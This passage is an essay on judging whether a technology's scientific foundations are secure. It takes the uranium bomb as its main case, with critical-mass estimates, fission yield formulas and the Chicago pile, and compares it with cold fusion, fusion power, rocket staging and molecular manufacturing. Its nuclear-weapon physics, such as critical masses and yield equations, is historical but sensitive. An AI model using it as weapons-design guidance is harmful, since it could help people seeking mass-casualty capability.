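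An average above one doesn't guarantee a chain reaction, because a neutron can also escape from the material or disappear into a nucleus without splitting it. The number that matters is the multiplication factor, k, which is how many neutrons from each fission go on, on average, to cause another. If a chain starts with N₀ neutrons, after n generations there are

N = N₀ × kⁿ.

When k is 0.9, a hundred neutrons become 90, then 81, and after 50 generations fewer than one is left. The total over all generations is N₀ / (1 − k), or ten times the starting number, so the material produces a fixed multiple of the neutrons supplied and then the chain stops. When k is 1.01, the chain grows by a factor of only 2.7 in 100 generations, but by about 21,000 in 1,000. Two piles of uranium can be almost identical, yet one with k just below 1 produces next to nothing, while in one with k just above 1 the chain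 grows until something stops it.

In a bomb, k has to be close to 2. A chain that starts from one neutron then takes about 81 doublings to split all 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei in a kilogram. *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025) calculates similarly that, with 2.13 new neutrons per generation, splitting 239 grams of plutonium takes about 72 generations and releases about 4 kilotons in 0.57 millionths of a second.

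Half of the fissions happen in the last doubling and 99.9% in the last ten, so a bomb that blows itself apart ten doublings too early releases only about a thousandth of the energy it otherwise would.

### Which nuclei split

In 1939 Bohr argued that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. Uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest, splits only when hit by a neutron with an energy of about 1 MeV or more, and otherwise tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler developed the theory in a paper that year.

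Bohr's theory predicted that uranium-235 on its own would have a cross-section for slow-neutron fission more than a hundred times that of natural uranium. A cross-section expresses how readily a nucleus reacts, as the effective target area it presents to a neutron, and is measured in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Alfred Nier at Minnesota separated a minute sample of uranium-235, and early in 1940 John Dunning's group at Columbia confirmed the prediction. They measured 400 to 500 barns, and today's value is 587, according to Mark Chadwick's *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021).

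Dunning set out to separate uranium-235, while Fermi stayed with natural uranium and looked for a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. He needed one because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. In 1939 the Columbia group found that the hydrogen in water absorbed too many neutrons, and Fermi and Szilard turned to graphite.

Bohr and Wheeler's theory also implied that an atom with 94 protons and a mass of 239, later called plutonium, would split much as uranium-235 does. Uranium-238 should turn into this atom after absorbing a neutron, so a reactor running on natural uranium would produce a second bomb material, which chemists could extract without separating isotopes. Mark Chadwick notes that physicists in the United States, Britain and Germany recognised this independently, probably before anyone had made plutonium.

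### Why intact ore was weak evidence

In May 1940 *Scientific American* reassured readers about uranium in an article called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". The French physicists had tested a large mass of uranium under water, and the chain reaction had died out. They cautioned that the result might hold only for their arrangement, but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

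Frisch's earlier argument from uranium ore had the same weakness. In his aleph.se post *Don't Worry*, the researcher Anders Sandberg says that a material's natural state is not a reliable guide to what engineers can do with it. In ore, uranium-235 is scarce, other elements absorb neutrons, and uranium-238 absorbs many more as they slow down. Engineers can change all of this, for example by arranging purified uranium in lumps inside a moderator, so that fewer neutrons meet uranium-238 while they are slowing down.

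By Bayes' theorem, finding the ore intact should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether a bomb was possible. The ore was equally certain to be intact whether a bomb was impossible or was possible but needed nearly pure uranium-235.

Sandberg adds that negative evidence from known conditions does count if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to new conditions. Neither was true of uranium. Natural uranium mixed with ordinary water does not sustain a chain reaction, and a block of natural uranium metal does not explode, but it was a mistake to apply these negative results to every possible arrangement.

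### A bomb on paper

Peierls, a German-born theorist at Birmingham, had published a formula for critical size in 1939 without putting any numbers into it. For natural uranium, the formula gave a critical mass of tons, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020). Early in 1940 Frisch, who had also moved to Birmingham, asked him what would happen with pure uranium-235.

A critical size exists because neutrons are produced throughout a ball of uranium but escape only through its surface. As the ball grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At the critical radius, neutrons are produced as fast as they are lost.

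Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, took 2.3 neutrons per fission, a fission cross-section of 10 barns and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre. They also assumed that almost every collision between a neutron and a nucleus would cause fission. The average distance that a neutron travels before a collision is then

λ = 1 / (nσ) = 2.6 centimetres,

where n is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and σ the cross-section. Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of 0.8λ, or 2.1 centimetres. A ball of that size weighs about 600 grams.

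They then considered how fast the reaction would run. A fast neutron covers 2.6 centimetres in 2.6 billionths of a second, so 81 doublings take about a fifth of a millionth of a second. Slow neutrons take about a ten-thousandth of a second per step. They calculated that a slow-neutron device would burst its container and stop after releasing about as much energy as ordinary high explosive. A bomb therefore had to work with fast neutrons, and so needed nearly pure uranium-235.

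For the energy released before the ball expands and the reaction stops, they derived

E = 0.2 M (r² / τ²) (√(r / r₀) − 1),

where M is the mass, r the radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A ball of twice the critical radius, weighing 4.7 kilograms, would release 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, or about 10 kilotons. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) puts this within a factor of about two of both wartime bombs. The agreement owes something to luck. Frisch and Peierls expected a tenth of a small bomb to split, which is about half a kilogram, while the Hiroshima bomb was more than thirteen times as heavy and split far less efficiently.

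In a summary for officials, Frisch and Peierls began by warning that the explosion would probably destroy the centre of a big city and that radioactive material would kill people several miles downwind. They wrote that the only uncertainty was the critical size, because their estimate relied on unconfirmed theory. They asked for work to start at once on separating a small amount of uranium-235, which would settle the question.

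"The only uncertainty" described the physics fairly but left out the engineering. Nobody had separated uranium isotopes in quantity. Frisch and Peierls estimated that separating 100 grams a day by thermal diffusion would take about 100,000 glass or metal tubes. The British committee that studied their proposal later rejected thermal diffusion in favour of another method.

### From 600 grams to 46 kilograms

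The critical mass of a bare ball of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, 77 times what Frisch and Peierls calculated. Their main mistake was overestimating the fission cross-section, which is about 1.2 barns for fast neutrons. Mark Chadwick thinks a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns misled them, because it covered every kind of collision in natural uranium, including those that only deflect the neutron. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) instead describes the cross-section they used as a hypothetical value twenty times the one already known.

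A wrong cross-section has such a large effect because the mass depends on the cube of the radius. If every cross-section is half as large, neutrons travel twice as far between collisions, the critical radius doubles and the critical mass is eight times greater. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, later used the formula

r₀ = (π / √3) × f × √(λ_F λ_T / (ν − 1)),

where λ_F is the average distance a neutron travels before causing fission, λ_T the average distance before any collision that matters for its escape, ν the number of neutrons per fission, and f a correction factor. With modern values it gives about 55 kilograms, which is close to the true figure for such a simple equation. Whether a bomb was practicable therefore depended, as far as physics was concerned, on a handful of quantities that laboratories could measure.

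| Estimate | Fission cross-section used (barns) | Critical mass of uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 0.6 |
| British committee, 1941, most likely | 2 | 9 |
| British committee, 1941, pessimistic | 1.5 | 43 |
| Oppenheimer, April 1943 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Modern value | 1.2 | 46 |

Frisch and Peierls's conclusion held because it did not depend on a critical mass as low as 600 grams. An aircraft can carry 46 kilograms of uranium. Producing that much at their proposed rate of 100 grams a day would take 15 months instead of six days, a serious delay, but the bomb would still be feasible. They had written that a larger critical size would increase the technical difficulties. Reed (2024), in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum*, calls the analysis "fundamentally sound".

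That is a fair verdict on the physics, but Frisch and Peierls were also lucky. Merle Tuve in Washington had published a measurement in 1939 that implied a fission cross-section of only about 0.4 barns. With that figure and their other assumptions, their method would have given a critical mass of about nine tonnes, and they might well have dropped the idea. Even the correct cross-section would have given about 300 kilograms, because they ignored that uranium scatters neutrons and so keeps them inside for longer. Their memorandum was a good basis for action because they identified the cross-section as doubtful and said how to measure it.

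### The British and American reviews

The memorandum reached Tizard, who asked Thomson to form a committee, code-named MAUD. James Chadwick, a member, knew of Tuve's measurement and saw that the memorandum's figure of 600 grams was almost certainly too low. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too small, since it was well below the area of the nucleus. With Frisch's help he measured the cross-section at Liverpool and found 1.5 to 2.1 barns for fast neutrons of different energies. These values were still somewhat too high, but they were close enough to replace the earlier guess with a usable range.

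In the summer of 1941, the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but had become convinced that a uranium bomb was possible. They expected a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 to do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million and that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. They acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass cannot sustain a chain reaction. But they thought their estimate of the critical size was very unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Their "pessimistic" estimate of the critical mass, 43 kilograms, turned out to be nearly right.

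American reviewers had the same published physics but were slower to focus on a bomb. In May 1941, a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton focused mostly on nuclear power. The first military use listed in Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* was radioactive material that aircraft could scatter over enemy territory. In July, a draft of the British report reached Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. According to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British report was influential in Washington because its authors were distinguished and it contained an actual plan. Bush then asked Compton to examine critical mass and destructive power directly.

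On 6 November 1941 the committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) told the Academy's president that quickly bringing together enough uranium-235 would produce a bomb, and that this seemed "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It estimated the mass required at between 2 and 100 kilograms, a wide range mainly because nobody had measured the fast-neutron cross-section in separated uranium-235. The committee did not think this uncertainty mattered very much, since a heavier bomb would also be more destructive.

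The physicists estimated some practical quantities much less accurately. Compton's committee expected the separation plant to cost up to $100 million and the other work about $30 million, but the whole project cost about $2 billion. The committee was right to allow three or four years, as the first test came after three years and eight months. The British date was at least a year and a half too early. James Chadwick separated the physics from the engineering when he told American visitors that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if someone could supply pure uranium-235.

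### The Chicago pile

Fermi's approach, which used natural uranium, also depended on measurements. In 1940 he and Anderson stacked graphite bricks, put a neutron source inside and found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to serve as a moderator. German physicists ran a similar test with impure graphite, concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. The New York Review of Books lists this as one of the main reasons they never achieved a chain reaction. A single wrong measurement could therefore lead physicists to reject a feasible method or to expect too much of one.

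Fermi could measure k using a column of uranium and graphite much too small to sustain a chain reaction. He put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. If it fell more slowly than leakage alone would explain, the material was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, and a large enough pile would sustain a chain reaction. In September 1941, a column eleven feet high gave k = 0.87, which meant that no pile of that material would work at any size. But Anderson and his colleagues could see that they might gain the missing 13% by using purer uranium and graphite and improving the density and arrangement.

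Over two months in the autumn of 1942 the group, now in Chicago, built and measured 16 more test piles. The final pile contained about 330 tonnes of graphite and more than 40 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. Fermi revised his prediction of the size at which it would sustain a chain reaction as each layer went on. On 2 December George Weil drew out the last control rod in steps. The rod was a strip of wood covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi predicted the effect of each step with a slide rule, and announced which one would make the neutron count climb without levelling off.

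That day k reached 1.0006, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The activity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, or 14 doublings, an increase of about 16,000 times. At k = 1.0006 one doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. This is slow because about 0.65% of the neutrons come from fragments some time after the nucleus has split. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than about 0.0065, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for people to control it.

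A pile that passed the 0.65% would not have exploded like an atomic bomb, although Soares and Yudkowsky's website describes that figure as the margin between a reactor and an explosion. It ran on slow neutrons, and Frisch and Peierls had calculated that a slow-neutron device would come apart early. The pile could still have wrecked itself and contaminated part of Chicago. Compton, who let the experiment go ahead inside the city, could not see how a true nuclear explosion could occur, but he worried about radiation.

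The pile confirmed that people could sustain a chain reaction, and it made large-scale plutonium production realistic. It did not test a fast-neutron explosion, which remained a calculation until July 1945, or show how plutonium from a reactor would behave in a bomb. In April 1944 Emilio Segrè's group found that such plutonium split spontaneously too often for the simple design that fires two pieces together, so Los Alamos had to develop a different one.

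### Approval before proof

The computer scientist Boaz Barak observes in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Windows on Theory, 2023) that the US government authorised the bomb project mainly on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations. At the time, nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction or shown that uranium-235 or plutonium, both available only in minute quantities, could be produced on a large scale. He finds it striking that the bomb was so hard to build yet fairly easy to predict, at least to within an order of magnitude.

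The record supports this, though the government approved the work in stages. Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941, before Compton's committee had finished. Roosevelt told him to move quickly but, according to *The Manhattan Project*, not to go beyond research and development. Roosevelt gave a tentative go-ahead for the bomb on 19 January 1942. The Department of Energy considers the essential pieces to have been in place by then, though it says that no single decision created the project. The Army took over the work that summer, before the pile had run. But Roosevelt did not authorise the full-scale uranium and plutonium plants until 28 December 1942, 26 days after the pile worked, according to OSTI, the department's information office.

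The government therefore committed itself in stages and made its largest commitment after the most important experiment. The "pen and paper" calculations also relied on measured values for the energy of fission, the number of neutrons and, by 1941, the fission cross-section. The table does not cover secrecy, which kept most people from seeing the evidence after the spring of 1940.

| Date | Evidence | What a careful observer could have concluded |
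|---|---|---|
| 1933–34 | Accelerators use more energy than they release; Szilard describes a neutron chain reaction | No known law forbids a chain reaction, but nobody knows of an element that would sustain one |
| January 1939 | Uranium splits and releases about 200 MeV per nucleus | A kilogram would release about 20 kilotons if all of it split; nobody knows whether fission can spread |
| Spring 1939 | Each fission releases more than one neutron | A chain reaction is possible in principle; it depends on how many neutrons are lost |
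| Early 1940 | A separated sample confirms that slow neutrons split uranium-235 | Intact ore reveals little about purified uranium; separating isotopes or finding a good moderator might work |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls calculate a critical mass of 600 grams from an assumed cross-section | An aircraft might carry a bomb that destroys a city; measuring the cross-section is urgent |
| Summer 1941 | Liverpool measurements lead to a range of 9 to 43 kilograms | A bomb is very probably feasible if industry can separate enough uranium-235; cost and date remain uncertain |
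| September 1941 | Fermi's test column gives k = 0.87 | This material will not run at any size, but purer material might |
| 2 December 1942 | The Chicago pile reaches k = 1.0006 | Controlled chain reactions work and reactors can make plutonium; a fast explosion is still untested |

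## How to test whether a technology's scientific foundations are secure

The forecast of a uranium bomb survived a large error in the critical mass, partly because the rest of the physics behind it was secure. A forecast has secure foundations when it depends on laws and measured quantities so well established that new findings are unlikely to overturn them. Six tests help to show whether a new technology is in that position:

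1. People know the laws that govern it.
2. Something in the world already has the ability in question, which makes it an existence proof.
3. Independent groups have replicated the key result.
4. Someone has measured the decisive quantity and compared it with the threshold it has to pass.
5. A design works on paper with a margin for error.
6. No step waits on a discovery that nobody has made.

All six are about feasibility, and none of them gives a date.

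### Known laws

In *Theoretical Applied Science*, Szabo (1994) says forecasters of distant technology should use only "mature, well verified laws of physics". He rules out designs for wormholes, which are hypothetical tunnels through space and time, because the physics behind them is too new. He also rules out dramatic breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting, because they would need a predictive theory that nobody has.

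The weather is an awkward case for this test because it shows that people can know the laws that govern a system without being able to calculate what it will do. Physicists have known the equations of moving air since the nineteenth century, but they cannot forecast the weather on a particular day months ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless.

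Known laws are most useful for ruling out designs. Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes rules for doing this from the 1992 book *Nanosystems* by Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularized the word "nanotechnology". Drexler rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics, such as a perpetual motion machine, and any device that needs a material stronger than those described by experiments or accepted physical models. A design that passes these rules may still fail for other reasons, as Szilard's beryllium chain reaction did.

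### Existence proofs

Birds showed, long before the first aircraft, that heavier-than-air flight is physically possible, but they did not show engineers how to build a flying machine. According to an essay from the University of Houston, copying birds kept people on the ground for a long time. Most early designs had flapping wings, which have to lift and propel at once and are far harder to build than they look. Early designers also left off the vertical tail because birds have none, though birds manage without one by constantly adjusting their direction.

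A natural example proves less about a proposed machine the more the two differ. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, can run for billions of years. But the Sun is held together by its own gravity, and its core produces only about 300 watts per cubic metre, roughly as much as a compost heap. A fusion power plant would need to produce thousands of times more power per cubic metre and confine its fuel without relying on gravity.

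Nature can also contain an existence proof that nobody has found yet. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago, when uranium-235 made up about 3% of natural uranium. Groundwater acted as the moderator. Some of the ore that Frisch thought was intact had therefore undergone chain reactions, so the lack of a known natural example is weak evidence that something is impossible.

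### Replication and cold fusion

Several laboratories detected fission within weeks of hearing about it, but cold fusion had the opposite history. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had run a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. One electrode was made of palladium, which absorbs deuterium. They reported that their cells gave off more heat than the current supplied and that no chemical reaction could explain the difference.

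Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment that spring. Researchers at Georgia Tech announced that they had found neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because their detector had been responding to heat. A few groups reported excess heat, but careful attempts at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell found nothing. In November a US Department of Energy panel concluded that the evidence was not persuasive and advised against special funding.

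The missing neutrons were an even bigger problem. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce either helium-3 and a neutron, or tritium (a heavier form of hydrogen) and a proton, about equally often. It is easy to work out how many neutrons should accompany one watt of heat:

- Average energy per fusion: 3.65 MeV ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules
- Fusions per second for one watt: 1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²
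- Neutrons per second: about half of that, or nearly 10¹²

If fusion had produced the heat that Fleischmann and Pons claimed, the neutrons would have given anyone working beside the cell a lethal dose of radiation. They reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, roughly twenty million times fewer than a single watt of deuterium fusion would emit. Physicists at MIT then showed that the gamma-ray signal the pair had offered as evidence for those neutrons was narrower than their detector could have recorded.

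Existing theory also gave reason to doubt the Utah claim. Two physicists calculated in 1989 that a pair of deuterium nuclei in an ordinary gas molecule would fuse at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ per second, and the nuclei are farther apart in palladium. Fusion at room temperature does happen in one known way. In 1956 Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley saw it in liquid hydrogen, where muons, particles like electrons but about 200 times heavier, pulled nuclei close enough to fuse. However, making a muon takes more energy than the resulting fusions release, and the Utah cells had no source of muons.

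Supporters of cold fusion replied that palladium varies from sample to sample, which would explain the failed replications, and that an unknown reaction might release heat without neutrons. The first point is reasonable, because a replication can fail due to how it was carried out. But the second requires accepting new nuclear physics based on heat measurements that others could not reproduce. A Google-funded group spent several years looking for the effect again and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of it.

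Successful replication also has limits, because it can confirm a measurement without showing that the interpretation is correct. Between 1934 and 1938, several laboratories repeated Fermi's experiments on uranium and found the same radioactivity, but they wrongly agreed with him that it came from elements heavier than uranium.

### The decisive quantity and controlled fusion

For a chain reaction the decisive quantity is k, and the threshold is 1. Researchers who want to generate power from very hot fuel have had a similar threshold since 1955, when the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a fusion reactor would have to achieve. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which releases 17.6 MeV per fusion. At more than a hundred million degrees it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. For the plasma to keep itself hot, its density n, temperature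 T and confinement time τ (roughly, how long it holds its heat) must satisfy

n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV, or about 170 million degrees, would have to hold its heat for two seconds.

Physicists already knew how readily these nuclei fuse, and the United States had set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But nobody could calculate how plasma would leak heat and escape from magnetic fields. In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a large machine at Harwell, was producing neutrons. Cockcroft, who now directed the laboratory, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in hot plasma. By May his staff had found that the neutrons came from instabilities accelerating a small number of nuclei into the rest. This process could never lead to a power source, so detecting neutrons was not evidence of progress toward one.

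Replication helped fusion research a decade later. Western physicists doubted Soviet reports of a plasma at about ten million degrees in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber. In 1969 a British team took a laser to Moscow, measured the temperature and confirmed the claim. Tokamaks then fell short of Lawson's threshold by a factor of tens of thousands, but by the late 1990s the Japanese machine JT-60 had come within about a factor of two.

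Researchers also measure gain, or Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. The JET tokamak in England reached about 0.67 in 1997. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses a small capsule of fuel with lasers, released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy using 2.05 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 1.5. In April 2025 it released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of just over 4.

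These results passed a threshold for the fuel, but a power plant must generate more electricity than it uses. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. If a plant converted 8.6 megajoules of heat into electricity at 40% efficiency, it would recover about 3.4 megajoules, a little over 1% of the electricity used. This facility was not designed to generate power, and more efficient lasers would help. A plant would also have to make its own tritium, withstand years of neutron damage and run almost continuously, and nobody has yet demonstrated all of this together.

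ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should produce ten times the power used to heat its plasma. In 2024 its managers moved the start of deuterium-tritium operation to 2039. Private companies are more hopeful. Helion, an American firm, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. As of late 2026, about seventy years after Lawson's calculation, there is still no commercial fusion plant. Cold fusion was given a date and a price before it had a reliable result. Controlled fusion still has no firm date for commercial power, even though its nuclear physics has been sound for generations.

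### Exploratory engineering and the rocket equation

Exploratory engineering is Drexler's term for using established physical law to work out what future machines could do, before anyone can build them. It resembles the early design stage of ordinary engineering, but it produces knowledge about what is possible. Its modest aim, according to the passages of *Nanosystems* that Phoenix quotes, is to give "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". Showing that one crude design would work also shows that better engineers could do at least as well.

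A margin for error matters most when nobody can build the machine yet, because the designer can't make a prototype and correct it. The designer has to allow for mistakes in advance by assuming weaker materials and lower efficiency than the real machine is likely to have.

Drexler's favourite example is spaceflight. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes a post from the same year in which he pointed out that early twentieth-century engineers could not build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. That was enough to make those who studied the matter confident that rockets could reach orbit.

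The calculation starts from an equation that the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903. A rocket gains speed by throwing exhaust backwards. If the exhaust leaves at speed vₑ, and the rocket's mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns its propellant, its speed increases by

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁).

Turned round, this gives the mass ratio that a rocket needs:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ).

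Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance (Homo Deus Lab, *Rocket Staging*). With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the ratio of launch mass to final mass is e^(9.4/3), or about 23. Propellant must therefore make up nearly 96% of the rocket's mass at launch, leaving just over 4% for tanks, engines and payload.

A single-stage rocket of ordinary construction can't reach orbit. Embry-Riddle's *Worked Examples*, a set of university exercises, includes a problem that assumes structure makes up 6% of the combined mass of structure and propellant. With no payload, such a rocket has a mass ratio of 1/0.06, or about 16.7. Its top speed is 3 × ln(16.7), or 8.4 km/s, which is still too slow to reach orbit.

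Staging avoids the problem because the rocket drops its empty tanks and engines on the way instead of continuing to accelerate them. If two stages each provide 4.7 km/s, each needs a mass ratio of only e^(4.7/3), or about 4.8. For a rocket that weighs 100 tonnes at launch and has the same 6% structure, the masses are as follows.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mass at ignition (tonnes) | 100 | 15.8 |
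| Propellant burned | 79.1 | 12.5 |
| Structure dropped | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Mass left over | 15.8 | 2.5 (the payload) |

The design also has room for error. If the structure turns out to be twice as heavy, at 12%, the rocket still puts about one tonne into orbit. The payload falls to zero only when the structural share reaches about 21%. Someone who knew only roughly how much a fuel tank would weigh could therefore be confident in the conclusion. Burning hydrogen with oxygen would also help, because the faster exhaust, at about 4.5 km/s, lowers the ratio for the whole trip to about 8.

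The same equation shows the limits of chemical rockets. i4is, an organisation that studies interstellar travel, puts practical mass ratios between about 10 and 40, which limits a rocket's speed to between two and four times its exhaust speed. A rocket with a 3 km/s exhaust would need a mass ratio of about e^1000, which is more than 10⁴⁰⁰, to reach 1% of the speed of light.

Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation and proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen as propellants in 1903. His work on staging, which he called "rocket trains", came out in 1929, although Fourmilab's review of Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance* credits him with showing by 1903 that a multistage rocket could reach orbit. The first satellite was launched in 1957, 54 years after the equation, and Tsiolkovsky could not have told from the equation whether the wait would be ten years or two hundred.

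Showing that something is impossible is harder than exploratory engineering, because the argument must cover every design. In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Rutherford, argued that a shot to the Moon was impossible because the most violent explosive holds only about a tenth of the energy needed to lift its own weight out of the Earth's gravity. His figures were right, but a rocket leaves nearly all of its propellant behind, so the propellant only has to lift a small payload.

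*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) lists other successes. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued from known physics that people should be able to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Alan Turing described what computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one. Like Haldane's forecast, these are remembered successes, so they are weak evidence that the method usually works.

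### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Drexler developed exploratory engineering to support a much bolder proposal. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", devices that would build things by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. *Nanosystems* replaced these with a desktop factory of tiny conveyors and robot arms, made of stiff, diamond-like materials. People call this molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing. Its central step is mechanosynthesis, which uses mechanical positioning to make a chemical reaction happen at a chosen spot.

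Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed the subject in about 2015, lists Drexler's calculations that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second and that a factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if every operation added one atom, the job would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. Drexler's arm design has about four million atoms, so that many arms would weigh less than half a gram in total. He expects the effects to be enormous because the factory could also make another factory.

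His case for feasibility is that living cells are full of molecular machines that build other molecules with great precision, and that the physics of chemical bonds is well understood. Szabo accepted this completely and wrote in 1994 that no new scientific discoveries were necessary.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, disagreed. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that the simple answer to how soon such robots would arrive was "never". He argued that to control a reaction, a robot would have to hold every atom nearby, in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. Its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in that space and too sticky to release the atom in the right place.

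*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the two men's letters about this in a chemistry magazine. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them, because bonds to neighbouring atoms are enough to hold each atom in place. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon crystals, and that a device that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that people had failed to find for centuries.

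Drexler then said that his factories contained no enzymes. Machines would bring the molecules together in a vacuum and keep them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but rarely the one you want. He said he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would be reliable.

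Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley had ruled out a design that nobody was defending, much as Bickerton had. Smalley's last objection was much better, because whether the list of reactions is long or short is a question about chemistry that we can't answer from general physical laws or the existence of enzymes. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who has worked on moving single atoms, takes a similar view. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that Smalley misunderstood key aspects of the idea but raised other important criticisms. Moriarty praises Drexler's choice of material but has never seen why the scheme should extend to nearly all other materials.

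Richard Jones, another physicist, read *Nanosystems* closely and found no obvious errors or violations of physical law. But in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he expects the plan to be far harder to carry out than its supporters think. Small parts have a lot of surface for their volume, so surface forces that hardly affect a car engine can make them stick. Heat also constantly jostles them, an effect called Brownian motion. The supporters also disagree about how to get from present tools to the first factory. Drexler would start with soft materials such as proteins, while Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle want to build with diamond directly.

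In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones calls cell biology Drexler's most compelling argument, but he also limits what it proves. Cells show that some nanotechnology is possible, as birds showed that flight was. But cells are soft and wet, and they make use of stickiness and Brownian motion, so they don't show that nanotechnology can consist of rigid gears in a vacuum.

Brownian motion is the objection that a calculation can best address. A part held in place with stiffness kₛ jitters at temperature T by a typical distance of

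σ = √(k_B T / kₛ),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature k_B T is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the jitter is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. A part a hundred times softer jitters by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than that whole distance. This is why Drexler wants stiff materials. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that scanning microscopes have positioned atoms precisely at room temperature for decades. This is good evidence that a tip can be steady enough, though the tip belongs to a large, rigid instrument and has no tiny moving joints of its own.

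The other objections are harder to quantify. Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, call several of Jones's points well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers". Phoenix goes further and says that scientists who cannot name a specific error should say "I don't know" and let engineers try. That is a fair reply to people who declare the idea impossible, but it does not answer Jones's criticism that many vital components in *Nanosystems* are still "black boxes", because critics cannot find a specific error in a mechanism that nobody has worked out.

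Drexler compares his work to the calculations that preceded the Manhattan Project. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces a passage in which he says that rejecting molecular manufacturing because its effects sound too large is like rejecting data on uranium-235 in 1940 because one does not believe an explosive could be a million times more powerful. He is right that the size of an effect is no argument against its feasibility. But Frisch and Peierls had one doubtful number to check, while Drexler's plan depends on a long series of reactions and parts, with no single measurement that would settle whether they work together.

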